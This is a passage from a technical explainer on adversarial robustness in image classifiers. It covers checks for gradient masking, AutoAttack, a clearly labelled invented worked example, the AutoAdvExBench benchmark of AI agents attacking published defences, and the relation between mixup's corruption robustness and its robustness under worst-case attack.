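**Attacks without gradients.** If a network's gradients are misleading, attacks that rely on them may all fail for the same reason. Square Attack avoids this by trying changes to the image and checking the network's output scores. Other attacks need only the predicted class, which leaves a defence fewer ways to interfere with them by accident. Both kinds have less information than PGD, so they should do worse. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results image by image, since even a few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds suggest that PGD is missing something. Athalye and colleagues add a simpler test, which is to try 100,000 random points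 within the perturbation budget. These should not include an adversarial example where PGD found none.

A white-box attacker can use any example that a transfer attacker can, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. If it does, there are adversarial examples that can be found by following another network's gradients but are missed by following the network's own. The strength of this test depends on the source network, which should resemble the target as closely as possible, so the source for a mixup network should be another mixup network. Examples that fool several source networks at once transfer even better.

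One way to check a claimed gain is to raise the attack's budget, the most it may change each pixel. At a budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The network must then give the same answer for all of them, which is right for one image in ten on CIFAR-10. Any accuracy above that means the attack is failing. With no limit at all, a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows. These tests catch only gross errors. The IAT networks passed them and still lost several points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

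The attack has to target the whole defence, including everything that happens to an image before the final prediction. If a step is randomised, the attack has to average gradients over many draws. Some defences use a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Athalye and colleagues attack these by running the real step forwards and substituting a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

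*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which had claimed white-box robustness, using attacks designed to work around unusable gradients. Seven of the defences relied on such gradients. Six of those failed completely, with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh failed in part. Adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on them, and it kept 47% accuracy. For mixup inference, an attack on the full defence removed nearly all of the reported gain.

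If a defence uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest first attacking it with the random choices fixed. An attack that fails even then probably contains a mistake. Once the attack works, researchers can gradually restore the randomness and see how much it contributes.

Most of these checks test the quality of the attack, and a network can pass them while having no robustness at all. A network trained with plain mixup is an example. PGD beats FGSM against it, white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and a large enough budget brings accuracy to almost zero. This means PGD works properly, so the accuracy of about 0% measured under PGD at 8/255 is believable.

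### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack performs several of these checks in one run, since it includes different losses and a gradient-free attack. Its settings are fixed, so inventors cannot pick a step size that favours their new method, even unintentionally, and results from different papers are easier to compare.

The program attacks whatever model the researcher passes to it. If that is the bare network, without the blending or clean-up step that the defence adds, the attack is oblivious to the defence. If the step is included but has no useful gradient, three of the four attacks lack the gradients they need, leaving only Square Attack.

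Randomised defences are harder to evaluate. The gradient from a single random draw is a noisy estimate of the average prediction's gradient. Square Attack keeps a change if it makes the model's scores worse, so with random scores it will keep useless changes and reject good ones. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences averages gradients over several draws, but the evaluator still has to decide how many draws are enough and whether the average is the right thing to attack.

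Randomness can also make AutoAttack look too successful, because an image counts as broken after one unlucky draw in any of the four attacks.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented and describe an imaginary CIFAR-10 network trained with a new form of mixup. Its claimed robust accuracy is 35.5% at 8/255, based on a 1,000-step PGD attack. A network with standard training has 0% under the same attack.

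| Attack (invented results) | Accuracy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | |
| FGSM | 68.0% | |
| PGD, 20 steps | 41.0% | Passed: below FGSM |
| PGD, 100 steps | 36.0% | Failed: still falling after 20 steps |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 35.5% | Passed: almost no further fall |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 34.0% | Passed: small change |
| PGD, 100 steps, score-difference loss | 22.0% | Failed: far below ordinary PGD |
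| Square Attack | 27.0% | Failed: below ordinary PGD |
| Transfer from another mixup network | 58.0% | Passed: above white-box PGD |
| PGD, unlimited budget | 0.0% | Passed |
| All attacks at 8/255, image by image | 18.0% | |

The claim of 35.5% is wrong because ordinary PGD had converged without finding many of the adversarial examples that exist. At least 7% of all the test images were still classified correctly after ten restarts of PGD but misclassified under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and changing the loss revealed even more vulnerable images. The defence is entirely in the network's weights, so the white-box attacks already take all of it into account, and the problem must be how PGD searches.

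The highest accuracy under attack that the inventors could defend is 18%, whereas a paper with only the FGSM row would have reported 68%. Even 18% is probably too high. It is four points below the accuracy under the score-difference attack, the best single attack, so that attack must also have missed some images. Nobody has run it for more than 100 steps or with restarts, and it is unclear whether any gain over standard training would remain if someone did.

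Neither the transfer attack nor the unlimited-budget test revealed a problem, although PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 17 points. Several papers on mixing have relied on these same two checks to rule out gradient masking.

### Can AI agents do the adaptive part?

Careful re-evaluation is slow and often tedious, and few people do it. In their study of the 2018 conference papers, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-examined earlier defences.

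When Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, the alternative to designing an attack by hand was a fixed program like AutoAttack. An AI agent that reads the paper, studies the code and writes a new attack works much more like a human expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, introduces a benchmark to measure how well agents can do this.

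AutoAdvExBench gives an AI agent the description and code of a defence, and the agent has to produce adversarial images. The search for defences began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code no longer ran, usually because it needed outdated software, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be simple and readable.

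The best agent on the course exercises, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The exercises also implement published defences, so much of the difficulty of the real ones seems to come from their untidy research code. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence didn't help significantly, which suggests that the agent could not yet turn a known idea into a working program.

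These figures are from March 2025 and are too old to show what current agents can do. The task suits AI agents because success is easy to verify. Anyone can run the altered images through the defended network, confirm that the changes stay within the budget and count the mistakes. An agent that finds a working attack has refuted the robustness claim, whatever its record on other defences.

An agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret, and how much evidence it provides depends on how often the agent succeeds when an attack exists. Suppose 90% of new defences are breakable. If an agent that breaks 21% of the breakable ones fails on a new defence, the chance that the defence is breakable only falls from 90% to 88%. If the agent breaks 95% of them, the chance falls to 31%.

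## Does robustness to natural shift carry over to worst-case attacks?

Mixup's robustness to natural shift mostly does not carry over to worst-case attacks. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions from 73.6% to 79.0%. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, the mixup network had 6.7% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for standard training. The two kinds of robustness are mathematically connected, but too weakly for a gain of this size to hinder an attacker.

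### An average and a maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, set the two quantities side by side. (Leslie Rice, the first author, also led the study of robust overfitting.)

average-case loss = E[ average over δ ~ P of L(x + δ, y) ]

worst-case loss = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

P is a distribution of changes, such as random noise, and Δ is a set of allowed changes, such as all those of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Robustness to natural shift is measured by average performance over P, because even when fog ruins a photograph, nobody has chosen the fog that the network handles worst.

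The linear score that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM shows how far apart the two can be. With 3,072 weights of the same size m, random changes of ε up or down typically move the score by ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is εm√3072, or about 55εm. An attacker moves it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3,072εm, which is 55 times more. (With unequal weights the ratio is smaller.)

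At ε = 8/255, random noise typically moves the right class's lead by about 1.7m, and a worst-case attack moves it by about 96m. If the lead is 2m, the classifier is right on about 87.5% of the noisy copies of the image. If better training raises the lead to 6m, that figure rises to 99.97%. The attacker then has to change each pixel value by about 0.5/255 instead of 0.17/255, but both are far below 8/255, so robust accuracy is still zero.

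### Mixup on damaged images and under attack

The standard test of natural robustness on CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. *PixMix* reports CIFAR-10-C accuracy for the same networks it tests against PGD at 2/255. Of the methods in the table below, AutoAugment applies combinations of image changes found by an automatic search, and AugMix blends several altered versions of one image.

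| Training on CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | PGD, 20 steps at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| Cutout | 74.1% | 4.0% |
| CutMix | 73.5% | 7.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| Mixup | 79.0% | 6.7% |
| AugMix | 87.6% | 13.2% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% |

Mixup and AutoAugment improved accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it under attack. AugMix and PixMix, which helped most with corruptions, also did best under PGD, so the two kinds of robustness are somewhat related. But PixMix gained 17 points on corrupted images and only 9 under a weak attack, which still fooled it on four images in five. The more recent S²-FracMix shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-100.

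On CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 50.0% to 52.0%, and its PGD accuracy was again slightly below that of standard training. Mixup also made predictions steadier on sequences in which a CIFAR-10 image gradually changes, for instance by zooming or brightening. The prediction changed between neighbouring frames 2.9% of the time with mixup and 3.4% without.

Researchers usually report results on ImageNet-C, the corresponding ImageNet test, as a mean corruption error. This measure is scaled by the errors of an older network and does not convert to accuracy. Mixup lowered it from 78.2 to 72.7, but none of these ImageNet networks withstood PGD.

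Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, found the same split in a larger ImageNet benchmark. They trained several architectures with and without each of 11 techniques, changing nothing else. Mixup and AugMix usually made networks more robust to natural corruptions, but usually made them less robust when they had to classify an image correctly under every attack in a set. They report this for the two methods together, so it is weaker evidence about mixup alone. They do report separate results for robustness to different ways of decoding and resizing image files, which mixup improved and AugMix reduced.

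### Errors in noise imply adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the strongest case that the two problems are really one. Suppose a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

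d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the certified radius of randomised smoothing, with μ = 1 − p. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away. The contrast comes from the number of dimensions and doesn't require the classifier to behave strangely.

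Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether this prediction holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with standard training and for networks trained on noise. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

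They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong (with μ below one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and every other shape puts errors closer. The theorem does not apply directly to the clean image, but it rules out a network that makes ordinary mistakes on noisy copies and is still hard to attack there.

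The same formula shows why reducing average-case errors adds so little worst-case robustness. Suppose a linear classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image falls from 26.4% to 21.0%, as much as mixup gained across all corruptions. At σ = 0.1, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.063 to 0.081. For it to reach 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, the error rate in noise would have to fall below one in 10⁶⁷. Ford and colleagues stress that robustness at larger distances requires almost perfect accuracy in heavy noise.

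They recommend testing new defences on corrupted inputs, because several defences that relied on masked gradients also failed to improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this check is a reason to doubt a defence, but passing a broader corruption test is much weaker evidence that the defence withstands attacks, since mixup does well on CIFAR-10-C and has almost no accuracy under PGD.

The errors an attacker finds may also differ in kind from ordinary mistakes. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes and trained networks on practically unlimited data. Ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the attack to images that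 the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect in that task, which partly supports Ford and colleagues. Mixup's blends cover far fewer of the directions leading away from the data, so mixup has less influence in the regions where most adversarial errors seem to lie.

### What adversarial training does to natural shift

If robustness to natural shift and robustness to worst-case attacks were the same property, adversarial training should help with natural corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five corruption severities, except in the last row.

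| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

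Adversarial training gained 4.6 points overall but lost 18 in fog and 30 on the most severe contrast reduction. A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained network learns to ignore faint differences, because an attacker could have created them. Fog and low contrast make the real details of an image just as faint.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from a similar experiment that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and chose ten common perturbations that overlap as little as possible. They measured robustness as accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean images, so a score of 1 means no loss.

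A ResNet-18 trained on all ten natural perturbations averaged 0.97 on them, compared with 0.85 for standard training. Under white-box PGD, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for standard training. Training on nine of the perturbations helped slightly with the tenth, so robustness carried over to new natural perturbations but not to attacks.

In the other direction, a network trained on PGD examples scored 0.42 under PGD and averaged 0.85 on the common perturbations, the same as with standard training. "Independent" is a misleading description of that result, because adversarial training had large effects on individual perturbations that happened to cancel in the average. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for translation.

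The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and much of the difference comes from the choice of corruptions. Eight of the 15 corruptions that Ford and colleagues averaged are noise or blur, compared with two of the ten that Laugros and colleagues used. In Ford and colleagues' results, adversarial training gained an average of 11.8 points on noise and blur and lost 3.4 on the others. If noise and blur had one fifth of the weight, as in Laugros and colleagues' benchmark, the overall gain of 4.6 points would become a loss of 0.4.

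Small details of a benchmark can also affect the results. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the same corruption as compressed images.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the network. Tang and colleagues found that it made convolutional networks, such as ResNets, less robust on ImageNet-C but helped a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. One form of adversarial training raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0% and its ImageNet-C score (where higher is better) from 30.0 to 42.3.

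Other choices had opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness. When Tang and colleagues trained all architectures the same way, convolutional networks did best on natural corruptions and transformers under attack. Pretraining on a larger set of photographs improved results on every natural test but reduced robustness to the combined attacks.

A network can gain worst-case robustness while becoming less accurate in random noise. On handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues found that switching from standard to adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 78.2% in Gaussian noise, and from 81.4% to 27.5% when random pixels were turned black. Earlier research had suggested that a digit classifier can resist small per-pixel changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, and the adversarially trained network seems to do so. This rounding makes the network far from linear, so Ford and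 colleagues' prediction does not apply.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose a single property that should help with both kinds of robustness, and they connect it directly to mixup. Draw a line from a training image to an adversarial version of it that the network assigns to another class. Along the line, let g be the probability of the original class minus the probability of the new one. Boundary thickness is the average length of the stretch where g lies between two limits α and β:

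thickness = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · (share of the line where α < g < β) ]

Here x_r is the training image and x_s is its adversarial version. Yang and colleagues mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75. With these values, thickness is the distance over which the original class leads by less than 75 percentage points. A thin boundary means the network switches abruptly from one confident answer to another.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with mixup had the thickest decision boundaries, followed by networks with standard training and then networks trained without the usual penalty on large weights. Accuracy on corrupted images followed the same order for ResNets, VGG networks and a DenseNet. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and less robust overfitting.

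They also prove that mixup's ideal solution is the best possible in one sense. Along a segment between two images of different classes, g can range from −1 to 1. If we divide that range into four bands of width 0.5, the shares of the segment where g falls in each band add up to at most 1, so at least one band gets no more than a quarter. A linear change from one class to the other gives every band exactly a quarter, so no other function can make the smallest share larger. The same argument works for any whole number of equal bands.

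The supplementary materials, which contain the proof, also state its limits. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that the network matches the mixup labels exactly on every segment. It is unclear whether a network that only comes close would have nearly the greatest thickness. A function that swings back and forth several times between the two classes can also be just as thick by this measure as the linear solution, although it is easier to attack.

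The proof also concerns thickness along segments between training images, whereas the experiments measure it towards adversarial examples. The increase measured in the attack direction is therefore a separate finding, and part of it may reflect lower confidence, as with mixup's smaller gradients. For a two-class linear classifier with these limits, thickness is about 1.95 divided by the length of the weight vector if the segment spans the full range between the limits, so halving the scores doubles the thickness.

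Yang and colleagues' own results show that a thicker boundary does not necessarily improve worst-case robustness. They trained ResNet-18 with mixup and with "noisy mixup", which sometimes replaces one of the two images in a blend with random noise and labels the noise as an extra class, "none".

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted images | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
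| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| | Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 25.7% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | Noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

The mixup network's 78.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is close to the 79.0% reported in *PixMix*, so that result seems reliable. Noisy mixup improved both kinds of robustness, which fits the idea that random noise changes images in directions that blending photographs does not. The gain under attack is less certain because PGD ran for only 20 steps and accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 varied by 3.3 points between training runs. Even if the 11.7% figure is accurate, it is far below the roughly 45% that adversarial training usually reaches in this test.

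### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice and colleagues argue that most users want something between the two extremes. They define a scale with one adjustable number, q:

loss at q = ( average over δ of L(x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, it gives more weight to rare, harmful perturbations and approaches the maximum loss. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely perturbations each give a loss of 0.1 and the last one gives 10. The result is 0.11 at q = 1, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100.

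In a space with 3,072 dimensions, harmful perturbations are so rare that random sampling misses them. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, 500 random draws gave an estimate of 1.2 at q = 1,000. Rice and colleagues instead made high-loss perturbations progressively more likely to be drawn, and obtained 5.0. The table gives their estimates at a budget of 0.03 (lower is better). The last column is the loss that PGD found.

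| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random noise produces the best network at q = 1 and q = 10, and adversarial training does from q = 100 upwards. Standard training is already worse than adversarial training at q = 10.

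Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a scale that is easier to interpret. They count an image as robust at tolerance ρ if the network classifies it correctly under at least a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations within the budget, or at least 99% of them when ρ = 0.01. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drop in clean accuracy in adversarial training, so a network allowed to ignore them can keep its accuracy.

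These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Average over random perturbations | At least 99% harmless | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training beat standard training by nine points at the 99% level, as intended, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under PGD, it had the lowest accuracy of the four methods. For most test images, at least 99% of perturbations were harmless, but PGD still found a harmful one among the rest. Robey and colleagues report that a smaller ρ makes their method more resistant to attacks but lowers its clean accuracy.

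Random sampling cannot check a tolerance small enough to approximate the worst case, though. In the linear example, an attacker at 8/255 can overcome a lead of 90m, but the chance that random signs would do so is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. Ignoring such rare perturbations is sensible if changes to the image come from a camera or the weather, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who computes them.

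Neither paper tested mixup, so we can only infer its place on these scales. At the worst-case end, it would be close to standard training, with almost no accuracy. At the average end, its place depends on the distribution. Mixup helps across the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, but when the Linz group drew random points at a fixed distance from test images, mixup networks changed their predictions most often. Mixup might therefore do no better than standard training, or slightly worse, on the uniform random noise that Robey and colleagues used.

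The scale used by Rice and colleagues would probably make mixup look more robust than it is, because it measures loss instead of accuracy. A loss of 18.14 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about one in 76 million, and mixup discourages such extreme confidence. If a mixup network misclassified the same images but still gave the right class a probability of 5%, its loss would be 3.0, much closer to that of the adversarially trained network, even though its accuracy would be no higher.
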